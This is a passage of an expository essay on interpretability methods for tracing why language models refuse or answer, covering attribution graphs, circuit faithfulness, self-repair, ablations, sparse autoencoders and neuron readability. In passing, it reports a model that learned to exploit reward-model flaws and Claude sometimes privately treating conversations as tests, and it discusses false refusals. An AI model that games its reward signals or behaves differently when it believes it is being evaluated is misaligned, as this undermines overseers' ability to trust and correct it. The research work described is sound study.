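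The remaining possibility was interference with attention itself. The heads normally match a query feature for "need an answer" with a key feature for "correct answer". When the text is harmful, a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" also becomes active on the query side. In other conversations, this feature is active when Claude detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It interacts negatively with harm features on the key side, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs, but hardly interacts with the "correct answer" features.

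Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can spoil an answer. Suppose the match between "need an answer" and "correct answer" gives the right option a score of 2, while the wrong option gets 0. If the head attends only to these two options, it gives the right one 88 per cent of its attention. Now suppose the right option also looks harmful, so "refuse and redirect" subtracts 2.2 from its score. Its score falls to −0.2, and its share of attention falls to 45 per cent. Claude still represents which option is correct, but the head passes on slightly more from the wrong one.

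Steering against "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Changing only the query-side input to a subset of middle-layer heads had the same effect. This narrower test is more convincing because it leaves the feature's other effects unchanged. The figure also matches the share of questions on which the "correct answer" features favoured the right option. If the questions the model still got wrong are the same ones on which these features didn't favour the right option, then steering recovered every correct answer the features could support, but the post doesn't compare the two sets.

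The harm part of the explanation is less certain. Suppressing the harm feature over the right option should also have helped, but it didn't do so consistently. Strengthening it over the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Anthropic suggests that Claude's assessment of harm may be spread over several features and layers, and notes that error terms also interact with "refuse and redirect".

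The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful text, so the effect depends on post-training. This value-like verdict is unusual because the user gets "A" instead of "B", and nothing in the answer looks like a refusal.

### Tracing neurons directly

Attribution graphs depend on a stand-in that takes a lot of computation to train and does not reproduce the model exactly. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Using the model's own neurons as nodes would avoid both problems, but researchers have usually assumed that neurons are not good enough for this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this assumption rests partly on an unfair comparison.

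Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the neurons' contributions have mixed. As with the residual stream, there is no reason to expect concepts to line up with those coordinates. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before this mixing, which reduced the number of nodes they needed by a factor of about 100.

They also changed the method of scoring the neurons. The standard one, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation step by step from its value on a changed prompt to its value on the original, and averages its effect on the answer along the way. This took ten passes backwards through the model, and the result can be noisy. Their alternative, RelP, needs only one pass. It replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same outputs on the prompt in question, and then computes

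score = (activation on original − activation on changed prompt) × effect of one unit on the logit difference

When the model multiplies two activations, RelP gives each half the credit. It calculates each unit's effect using the linear version of the model, but Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model. RelP also fixes the attention weights, so, like an attribution graph, it can't explain why a head attends to a word.

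The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the highest-ranking ones on 40 others. They set everything outside the chosen group to its average activation and measured

share preserved = (result with the group − result with nothing) / (result with the full model − result with nothing)

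They also did the reverse, averaging out the chosen group and keeping the rest, which should leave a share close to zero. A group of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests. It did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders, even though the autoencoders could use their error terms as extra nodes. The neurons also did well when the ranking used only the original prompts, without changed versions.

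The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranking neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 arrows to preserve over 80 per cent of the behaviour. A circuit with 200 nodes may be small, but this is too many arrows for anyone to read. They call it 10 per cent of the candidates, but it would be 20 per cent of their stated maximum of 500,000.

They then repeated the Dallas example on the post-trained version of Llama. The method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of a set of 50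 such questions.

The same steps appeared in a different model with a different kind of node, so they are less likely to be a product of the transcoder. But the match is partly due to selection, because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for, hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons, and chose a steering strength for each group.

Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did substantially worse than cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues object that those tests set every weakly active neuron to zero, so they don't show how well the full set of neurons would have done. But their own main benchmark compares neurons with sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders, and it only covers grammar, where the right answer depends on one property of the sentence's subject. A refusal may require many more neurons, particularly if it depends on a combination of words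 that are harmless by themselves, like "bleach" and "ammonia".

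## How to tell whether a traced path is the one the model uses

Suppose an attribution graph for the refused Python question shows a path from "kill" to violence, then to harmful requests, then to refusal. Most people would believe this path because they would explain the mistake the same way, which makes it *plausible*. It is *faithful* only to the extent that it matches what the model uses to reach the verdict, and a plausible path may not match. Most people would doubt a path that ran through punctuation marks, even if it were faithful.

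Faithfulness comes in degrees. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that every interpretation is an approximation that leaves something out. In an attribution graph, for example, the error terms represent whatever the features don't capture.

### Three standards for a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) contains widely used definitions. It traced how GPT-2 completes sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the book. The proposed circuit consists of attention heads that detect which name occurs twice and copy the other one into the answer. Let F be the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, M the full model and C the circuit, which the researchers ran by replacing everything outside it with average activations. They set three standards:

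- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. If we keep only the circuit, the behaviour should survive. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of the circuit's parts. If we remove the same parts from the circuit and from the model, both should suffer equally. If the model suffers less, something outside the circuit is helping it.
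- **Minimality:** for every part v, there should be some set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. In other words, v must make a difference at least when certain other parts are missing.

"Faithfulness" here has a narrower meaning than usual, because it compares only outputs. The researchers also tested a circuit with fewer heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so it was more faithful than their own, but removing parts at random quickly showed that it was incomplete. The larger circuit also failed. Random removals revealed no serious gap, but an automated search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, most of the model's original score.

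Another test is to predict what the model will do on new prompts. If GPT-2 relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make mistakes when both names occur twice. Adding a short sentence about Mary raised the share of prompts on which it preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John again instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, and that some heads responded to them in ways the original analysis didn't cover.

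### Two routes to the same refusal

In Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuit, either of two parts could be enough for a refusal. The same can be true of whole routes. Suppose the word "kill" leads to a refusal by two routes. On route A, it activates a feature for violence, which activates refusal features. On route B, an attention head responds to the word itself by promoting an apology, whatever the context. If either or both routes are active, the verdict, measured by the same logit difference as before, is +3, and the chatbot refuses. If neither is active, it is −1, and the chatbot helps.

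A researcher who knows only about route A can test it in the four ways that Miller and colleagues distinguish for circuits. She swaps activations between the "kill" prompt, which the chatbot refuses, and the "stop" prompt, which it answers.

| Prompt she runs | What she replaces with activations from the other prompt | Expected if A is the only route | Result with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill" | Everything except A | Refuses | Refuses |
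| "Stop" | Only A | Refuses | Refuses |
| "Kill" | Only A | Helps | Refuses |
| "Stop" | Everything except A | Helps | Refuses |

If she runs only the first two tests, she will conclude that route A is the whole explanation, and if she runs only the third, she will conclude that A plays no part. Someone who started with route B would make the same two mistakes about B.

We can reveal both routes by removing them together. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the verdict, but removing both changes it by 4. The completeness standard gives the same result. If C is route A, removing all of A leaves an empty circuit that scores −1, while the model still scores +3, a gap of 4.

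She can only remove B if she knows about it, though. To find it, she should remove A and then trace the refusal again in the damaged model.

### Components that compensate

*Interpretability in the Wild* found extra heads this way. Removing all the heads known to copy the right name reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. Tracing the behaviour again showed that other heads had taken over, and the paper selected the eight with the most influence. Four of these had already behaved much like the original heads, while the other four had behaved differently, including one that seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

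This is *self-repair*, in which later components make up for an ablated one. It differs from the invented case, where both routes were already working before the ablation. We can distinguish the two by measuring route B's contribution before and after removing A. If it stays the same, the routes were redundant, and if it grows, the model has compensated. In both cases, ablating A makes it look as if the model wasn't using A when it was.

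The 2022 researchers guessed that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so the network learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found in *The Hydra Effect* that self-repair doesn't require dropout. Even in models trained without it, when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated.

More recent work suggests that something similar happens in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, while contributions from layers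 further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

The researchers then changed the strength of one layer's contribution before passing it to the next layer. Doubling the contribution made the next layer push harder in the opposite direction. Removing it could make the next layer compensate by adding something in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the model.

Suppose layer 12 adds 10 to the harm reading and layer 13 subtracts 3, leaving 7. If we delete layer 12's contribution, layer 13 might add 2 instead of subtracting 3. The deletion would then lower the reading by only 5, from 7 to 2, although layer 12 had contributed 10.

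Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a contribution completely puts the model in a state it never normally enters, and that the compensation may come from a separate self-repair mechanism. A separate mechanism must be responsible in at least some cases, because backup heads were found in GPT-2, which is one of the two families without the layer-by-layer reversal.

The reversal also affects how we interpret active features. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer activates several candidate features and the next layer suppresses those that don't fit the context. They haven't tested this directly. If they are right, a harm feature at "process" could be a candidate that the next layer suppresses, and a path drawn through it would look plausible but be wrong.

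### Waking a dormant route

An intervention can also make an idle part of the model look like a cause. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers swap an activation along only one direction v:

patched activation = h + (p′ − p)v

Here h is the activation in the run we are changing, p is its projection onto v, and p′ is the projection in the run we copy from.

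Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. An input x gives the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

We run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. This changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the third unit is still 1. The output changed because the patch used the difference in the first unit between the two runs to switch on the second unit.

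Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the task with the names. They swapped activations between prompts that gave the two names in opposite orders, and measured how the model's preference for the right name changed. Swapping one MLP layer's entire hidden activation strengthened that preference by 8 per cent. Swapping only one direction within that activation, a direction they had optimised for its effect on the answer, weakened the preference by 46.7 per cent.

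It is suspicious that part of the activation has so much more effect than the whole. At least three quarters of the activation's dimensions can't affect the layer's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the ineffective portion of their direction and repeated the swap, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. In the same check on a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, and other experiments also supported that direction.

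In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this notion of an illusion also covers explanations we would want to accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The objection has some force against the small network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer turns the "illusory" direction into the one the network uses, so which direction counts as illusory depends on the choice of coordinates. In GPT-2, though, a comparable rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. The MLP layer might also contain two real signals that normally cancel out, which would explain why swapping the whole layer has so little effect. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because similar pairs would have to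 exist in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to change the output, since the patch does change it. But it limits what we can learn from a successful repair. Makelov and colleagues show that a small edit to a layer's weights can change a model's answer about a fact by activating a dormant pathway, even if the model never stored the fact in that layer. Likewise, an edit might stop a false refusal even if the edited layer played no part in causing it.

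### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if an explanation scores perfectly, others may too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

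Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. An algorithm can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". They tested two candidate algorithms, and both matched the same network perfectly under interventions, in 159 different ways altogether.

The figure of 85 probably overstates the problem, because a circuit with a harmless extra connection can count as a new circuit. A minimality test would remove some of these duplicates, but it wouldn't help choose between rival interpretations of the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

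When the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are far from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

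If we only want to predict or control a behaviour, we may not need the circuit the model actually uses, because any circuit that lets us do so may be good enough. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so circuits that give the same outputs on all four have little room to differ. But two proposed paths to a refusal could give the same results on a thousand test prompts and differ on the next one.

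### How the ablation affects the score

The 87 per cent score for the GPT-2 circuit also depends on how the researchers removed the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways, such as ablating single connections instead of whole heads, substituting activations from another prompt instead of averages, and ablating every token position instead of only some. Depending on the combination, the score could rise above 100 per cent or fall below zero.

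The share of the model's behaviour that a circuit appears to preserve also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. If we average first, the circuit preserves 2/2.05, or 98 per cent. If we calculate the percentages first, we get 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average 538 per cent. The original study averaged first, which hid large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found scores on individual prompts in the tens of thousands of per cent, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

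Miller and colleagues don't conclude that the scores are meaningless. To see what the differences represent, they used tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew the right circuit in advance. In one of them, a connection carries only information about each token's position. Setting it to zero destroys that information and breaks the program, but replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under the first ablation but not the second. When they matched the ablation used in the search to the one that defined the right circuit, three automatic search methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

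The same choice between swapping activations and setting them to zero arises with refusals. If we replace activations from the "kill" prompt with those from the "stop" prompt, the model still has the information that a user is asking a question about software. Setting the activations to zero removes that information too. We can therefore use the swap to find only what turns an answer into a refusal, rather than the whole mechanism of answering a user, which we would find by zeroing.

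The wording of the prompts also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes circuits found with one wording of the names task, tests them on other wordings, and finds that their scores change.

### An audit of neuron rankings

Most of these studies concern small models or a single circuit. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested whether common methods for ranking a model's parts by importance pick out the parts that matter. They used Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

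Researchers disagree about the best unit of analysis. Eswar and colleagues used rows of the weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, so setting the row to zero makes that number zero. They removed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked rows and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If the ranking is good, perplexity should rise only a little when the lowest-ranked rows are removed and a lot when the highest-ranked rows are removed.

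Two of the methods, integrated gradients and LRP, use attribution, which estimates how much each row contributes to the output. LRP does this by passing credit back from the output, layer by layer. The simpler methods use the size of a row's weights, its average activation, or a combination of weights and inputs known as Wanda. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after removing 30 per cent of the rows. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6.

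| Ranking method | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without the highest-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 66 | 1.54 million |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1.40 million |
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Average activation | 139,874 | 0.93 million |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 0.98 million |
| Random | 762,286 | 0.65 million |
| Weight size | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |

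In all five models, attribution was far better at finding rows that the model can do without. The evidence that it finds the most important rows is much weaker. In the table, ranking by weight size beats two of the three attribution rankings. Removing random rows already ruins the model, so the second column mostly compares ruined models.

Eswar and colleagues subtract the first column from the second and call the result the validity gap. By this measure, ranking by weight size works best for Qwen3-8B, which is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion in favour of attribution. Random rankings should have a gap near zero, but in Gemma the gap was about minus 3 billion.

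Rankings by average activation hardly changed when Eswar and colleagues used 8 text samples instead of 128 (a rank correlation of 0.994), and Wanda's changed even less. The LRP ranking was the least stable, at 0.913. So a method can produce nearly the same ranking each time and still misidentify the rows the model depends on.

They then applied the method to refusals in four post-trained models, the three Llamas and Qwen. Using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they looked for rows that pushed more strongly towards compliance on the harmful ones, and set those rows to zero. They also penalised rows that were important for ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attribution methods raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts about hate and crime to between 82 and 95 per cent, while refusals of the matching harmless prompts stayed at or below 8 per cent. Ranking rows by average activation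 instead cut refusals of hateful prompts from 49 to 12 per cent.

A control experiment removed the same number of rows from each layer, but chose them at random. The model then refused 26 per cent of harmful prompts about crime, compared with 93 per cent when the rows chosen by LRP were removed. For hate, it refused 27 per cent with random rows removed and 81 per cent with the LRP rows removed. The effect therefore depends on which rows are removed, not just on which layers they are in. The unedited model refused 49 per cent of the hateful prompts, so removing random rows lowered the rate. The LRP edit therefore gained 32 points over the unedited model, although it beat the control by 54.

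Eswar and colleagues claim that removing these rows is sufficient to produce refusals, but not that the rows are necessary or unique. The top 1 per cent of rows chosen by LRP and by integrated gradients overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent, yet removing either set produced refusals. This resembles the many circuits for XOR, but in models with billions of parameters. The experiment also doesn't explain any of the original model's refusals. It identifies rows that favoured compliance, and a refusal that appears when we delete them may have little in common with the one we wanted to trace.

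The edits for hate and crime had a side effect that did not appear in the matched pairs. On new prompts from a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, they raised false refusals from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent.

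## What can be traced in a model with billions of parameters

The clearest results about faithfulness come from networks with only a few units. Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards, but it has 8 billion parameters and 458,752 MLP neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers.

Each layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP, so the model has 64 sublayers. A signal from the word "kill" can pass through a sublayer and be changed, or skip it by staying in the residual stream. With two possibilities at each sublayer, there are 2⁶⁴ routes through the model, or about 18 billion billion. This is an undercount because it ignores the separate heads, neurons and token positions.

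Most of these routes may not matter. Suppose that every sublayer passes on 1 per cent of the signal it receives, and that the contributions add up. The signal at the end is then 1.01⁶⁴, or 1.89, times the original, and the 2,081 routes that use at most two sublayers carry 97 per cent of it. If every sublayer passes on 10 per cent, the same routes carry only 6 per cent. Real sublayers also amplify and cancel each other's contributions, so we have to measure how many parts a particular behaviour needs rather than infer it from the architecture. Making a verb agree with its subject took about 200 of Llama's neurons, or one in 2,300.

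A path that explains a model's response to one prompt may not explain its response to the next, because the model computes new attention weights and activations each time. Even a feature with a stable meaning can play different roles in different prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of the active Texas features was about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the feature's legal meaning hardly mattered there but could matter a great deal in another prompt. Likewise, a path from "kill" to the refusal of the Python question might not explain why the same chatbot refuses "How do I kill the lights?"

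People who disagree about whether large models can be understood are often arguing about different claims. The first is that we can say what any given neuron or feature does. The second is that we can find the parts of the model that produced a particular verdict. The third and most ambitious is that we can account for every verdict, including those on prompts nobody has tried. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because we could know what every part does without knowing which ones produced a verdict. Nor does the second imply the third, since the model may rely on different parts for the next prompt.

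### A model small enough to take apart

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer with only 104,000 parameters on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The model takes two outcomes as input rather than text. Each outcome has 23 tokens, one for each type of character, such as doctor, criminal or cat. Each token encodes the type, how many there are, and which outcome they belong to. The model has two layers, so it has 16 routes by the same count as before.

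It predicted people's choices in 77 per cent of the dilemmas held back for testing. No model could predict every choice, because people sometimes disagree about the same dilemma.

Goel and colleagues then generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how much each type of character changed the model's preference, adjusting for the number of characters on each side. A pregnant woman made the model 12 percentage points more likely to favour her side, a pushchair 11, a girl 9 and a boy 8. A criminal made it 10 points less likely, an old woman 6, a cat 5 and a homeless person 4. Ordinary men and women made little difference. Nobody could draw up such a list for a language model, because a word like "criminal" can describe a person, a lawyer's speciality or an unreasonably high price.

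They also looked for where in the model these preferences arise. The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals mainly in the second. However, they got these results by checking where attention weights varied a lot and correlated with the bias, without intervening on the model. They suggest that altering one head in the first layer could reduce the bias against criminals, but haven't tried it.

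For the last test, they extracted a moral weight for each type of character from the model's own choices and added up the weights on each side. The model's choice agreed with these totals in 92.1 per cent of real dilemmas, compared with 77.7 per cent for always picking the more common side. They then found 45 neurons, out of 256 in the second layer's MLP, from which a simple classifier could identify the side with the higher total 95 per cent of the time.

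Switching off these 45 neurons lowered the agreement by only 1.2 percentage points, about 8 per cent of the model's advantage over always naming the common side. Switching off 45 random neurons had almost no effect, so these 45 do contribute. But most of the verdict came from somewhere else in the model, even though its two layers have only 512 MLP neurons in total. A small model is easier to test thoroughly, but the tests may still not explain its verdicts.

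### One prompt at a time

Claude 3.5 Haiku is at the other extreme. Lindsey and colleagues found attribution graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts. Their published examples are the successes, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Each graph also took a person a few hours to understand, even for prompts of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's announcement of the study in March 2025. At three hours each, graphs for the 250 safe questions in XSTest would take one person about 19 working weeks. If the success rate stayed the same, about 60 of them would make sense, and each would explain a single token.

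Tracing is difficult partly because almost every prompt involved several pathways at once. When Claude says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one pathway starts from features for Jordan, and another starts from the word "sport" and promotes the names of sports in general.

The pathway researchers are looking for may also be a minor one. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One of these flaws was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model flaws contributed only weakly to this answer. Stronger pathways started from ordinary cooking features, such as one for herbs, which had apparently become linked to chocolate during training.

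Suppressing the features for reward-model flaws nevertheless changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak pathway can determine the answer when the alternatives are close. A researcher who found only this pathway could change the recommendation but would have missed most of what produced it.

Automation has since made it much easier to describe what is active in a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed that Claude sometimes treated a conversation as a test without mentioning it, which the researchers confirmed with other methods.

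The confirmation was necessary because training rewards descriptions that are useful to the second copy, whether or not they are true. Each description also covers only one activation, so we would still have to find out where that activation came from and whether it affected the verdict.

### Sparse autoencoders that disagree

Somebody has to decide what to label, whether a person or a program writes the labels. Features from a sparse autoencoder are a common choice, but they depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random numbers they started from.

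They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if the direction it reads from and the direction it writes to each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart's. In Pythia 160M, a small open model, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders had four times as many features, they shared 30 per cent. Most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly different, which makes the cut-off of 0.7 less arbitrary.

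Training more autoencoders helped only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many, but not all, of these unshared features were hard to interpret. One that could be interpreted responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match responded to a few characters inside a longer word.

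So an attribution graph for the Python refusal might go through a feature for violent verbs in one attempt and through separate features for weapons and commands in another. Both graphs could be accurate, just as maps of a town's postal districts and school districts can both be accurate. But we shouldn't conclude from the first graph that the model has a "violent verbs" step.

Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations, like the one described earlier, were more stable than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger autoencoders had less of it, which suggests that scale will not lead everyone to the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features can be reproduced. Paulo and Belrose did not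 test the cross-layer transcoders behind Claude's graphs, so we don't know how far their figures apply to them.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Neurons don't have this problem, since every researcher who opens the same model finds the same ones. The usual objection to them is polysemanticity, meaning that a single neuron responds to several different concepts. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still called this widespread, and used several AI agents to describe the concepts each neuron responds to.

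In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, rejected a view he had helped to establish. In recent models a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

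According to Cammarata, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually began with one concept and spread to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead put unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If Cammarata is right, we have some hope of tracing why two meanings share a neuron.

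In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns against treating the change from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement. One reason is that the models are different. A fairer comparison is Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL, which the Hindustan Times gives as about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is about 4 points either way, too small to explain the increase. A looser standard for what counts as "one meaning" could explain part of it.

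Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on this standard and on which activations we ignore as too weak. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks that about 97 per cent of neurons are free of arbitrary mixtures if we count only strong activations, but he has checked this only in small samples.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he doesn't think the work significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata replies that the exact score matters little and that we should ask why things share a neuron.

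But the standard does matter if we want to explain a false refusal. Suppose a neuron responds to both "kill a process" and "kill a person". We could say that it detects one thing, that something is being ended, or two things, commands and violence. The false refusal occurs because the model treats the two cases alike. If we label the neuron "ending something" and count it as readable, we hide the distinction we need to explain the refusal.

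*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, tries to avoid arguments of this kind by looking at what neurons do. It traces which earlier neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. Cammarata is one of the authors, so this isn't an independent check. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

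They also found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among the neurons in the model's experts increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This is good evidence that a typical prediction depends on relatively few neurons, but if the same share applied to Llama 3.1 8B, about 36,000 neurons would still be left at every token. The 2.9 per cent is also an average, so it could be low even if the model needed weak activations to refuse an unusual request.

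Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons by giving each one to another model, which had to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The model was right 95 per cent of the time when it had to tell activating passages from random text. A rough label is often enough for that, since a passage about ships is easy to tell from a random one. The accuracy could also be misleading for a neuron that is rarely active. If one passage in a thousand activates the neuron, and the model is wrong equally often on active and inactive passages, it would wrongly predict activity about 50 times for every time it did so correctly.

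A harder test was to switch off a neuron and replace its activations with values predicted from the description. For strong activations, the predicted values undid 73 per cent of the damage that any replacement could undo. So the descriptions capture much of what makes neurons useful to the model, but they miss a good deal even where they work best.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same list of numbers, so it can respond to unrelated texts and still have one effect. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron promotes the word "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron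 doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. This supports the view that neurons are readable, but it doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent. The "John" neuron could pass a test based on what it adds even if it fails one based on what activates it. The finding also covers only concepts contributed at once, and a neuron could contribute to a software command in one case and to a condemnation of murder in another.

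They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally represent something related to the fact. If moral verdicts work similarly, we might be able to read every neuron behind a false refusal and still not find one to blame. (In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap test whether neurons are useful for safety work.)

Nanda also objects that neurons can matter in combination, which would be a problem even if every neuron had one clear meaning. As the Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. A more realistic example is Claude's refusal, described earlier, to advertise bleach and ammonia together. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, before counting groups of three, and descriptions of single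 neurons don't tell us which combinations matter.

Cammarata expects understanding to become easier as researchers describe more of a network, because each explanation has to fit the ones around it, just as each answer in a crossword has to fit the answers that cross it. He suggests this might be most of what we need, but he calls that idea highly speculative, and nobody has described enough of a large model to find out.

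### Accounting for every verdict

Some critics think that nobody ever will. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a large model is probably impossible to explain in a form people can grasp. Their argument has four steps:

1. The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes.
2. People can only work with an explanation short enough to keep in mind, which means about a paragraph.
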